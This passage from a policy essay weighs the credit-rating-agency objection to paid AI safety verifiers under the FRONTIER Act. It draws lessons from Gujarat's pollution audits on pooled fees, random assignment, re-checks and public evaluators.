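The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says licensed verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. That goes beyond the Illinois audits, which check only compliance. Verifiers would also have much more discretion, and so more room to be generous.

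### The credit rating objection

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks such a market would repeat one of the main failures behind the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if one agency wouldn't give a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, much as it would license AI verifiers. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and too small to threaten the agency's survival.

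Customers might not correct this. A home buyer wants the house to meet a strict fire code because she will be inside if it burns. A company buying an AI system may prefer one from a lightly checked developer if that means more features, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Some evidence supports the comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. According to GlobalCapital's *SEC fine no panacea for ratings risk*, the incentive survived the reforms that followed the crisis, and issuers still pay whichever agency gives them the rating they like best.

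Lawyers who studied the crisis disagreed about the remedy. According to *Ratings Reform* (2011), some wanted to make rating agencies more liable or limit issuers' choice of agency, while others blamed a "regulatory license" and favoured deregulation. The second group argued that agencies could sell poor ratings because financial rules required investors to have them. AI verifiers could end up in the same position if a certificate brought legal protection, since developers would then pay for it even if nobody believed it.

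The main safeguard defenders cite is the licence, which Fathom says the government could revoke under the FRONTIER Act if a verifier's work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom also says the Act holds verifiers to the same public standard as developers. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills, adds that the Act includes rules on conflicts of interest.

Revocation alone is a weak deterrent. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but most of them carried on because nobody repeated their readings. With catastrophic risks, a verifier's mistakes might not come to light until the catastrophe happens. The threat of revocation would be much more credible if the government routinely re-checked verifiers' work and removed those who had missed obvious problems.

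### Ways to take the choice away from the developer

The simplest remedy is to pool the fees. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a shared fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. This removes the direct commercial tie between company and assessor, and companies could set it up without a new law. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a harsh report, and it would still control what the assessors could see.

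A public body could instead assign the assessors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that a developer couldn't replace a strict one. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. Gujarat's bonus scheme suggests a possible solution, because auditors there could earn 50% more by being more accurate, even though they couldn't choose their clients. A public body could likewise give more work to verifiers who find problems that others miss.

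Measuring the auditor's accuracy is the harder part. The colleges could check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures catastrophic risk. Proposals for an independent body to choose credit rating agencies ran into a similar difficulty over how to judge the agencies' performance. For AI, a second team could repeat selected tests or look for weaknesses the first had missed. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever commissions the work secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the developer's cooperation, a regulator could deliberately create a gap in some monitoring records and see whether the auditor noticed.

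Random assignment also works less well when there are few assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If five organisations were qualified to audit frontier developers and a company already worked with three of them, a random draw would pick one of those three 60% of the time. Auditors also need time to learn how a complex company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them to such companies for longer than a year.

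Re-checks by a supervisor would be useful whoever chose the auditor, and because there are only a dozen or so developers, the supervisor could repeat part of every audit. Finance offers a partial precedent: the Securities and Exchange Commission can examine registered rating agencies every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). Those examinations check an agency's compliance, though, while what the colleges did was closer to rating a sample of its bonds again.

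A government could also employ the evaluators itself. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models, and the EU's AI Office has the legal power to do so. Public evaluators don't depend on developers for business, but a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may prefer favorable results, and it has to compete with the high salaries AI companies pay. Public inspection had also disappointed in Gujarat, which is why the state introduced private audits. It got better results when private auditors did most of the measuring and people with no stake in the plants' business repeated some of it.
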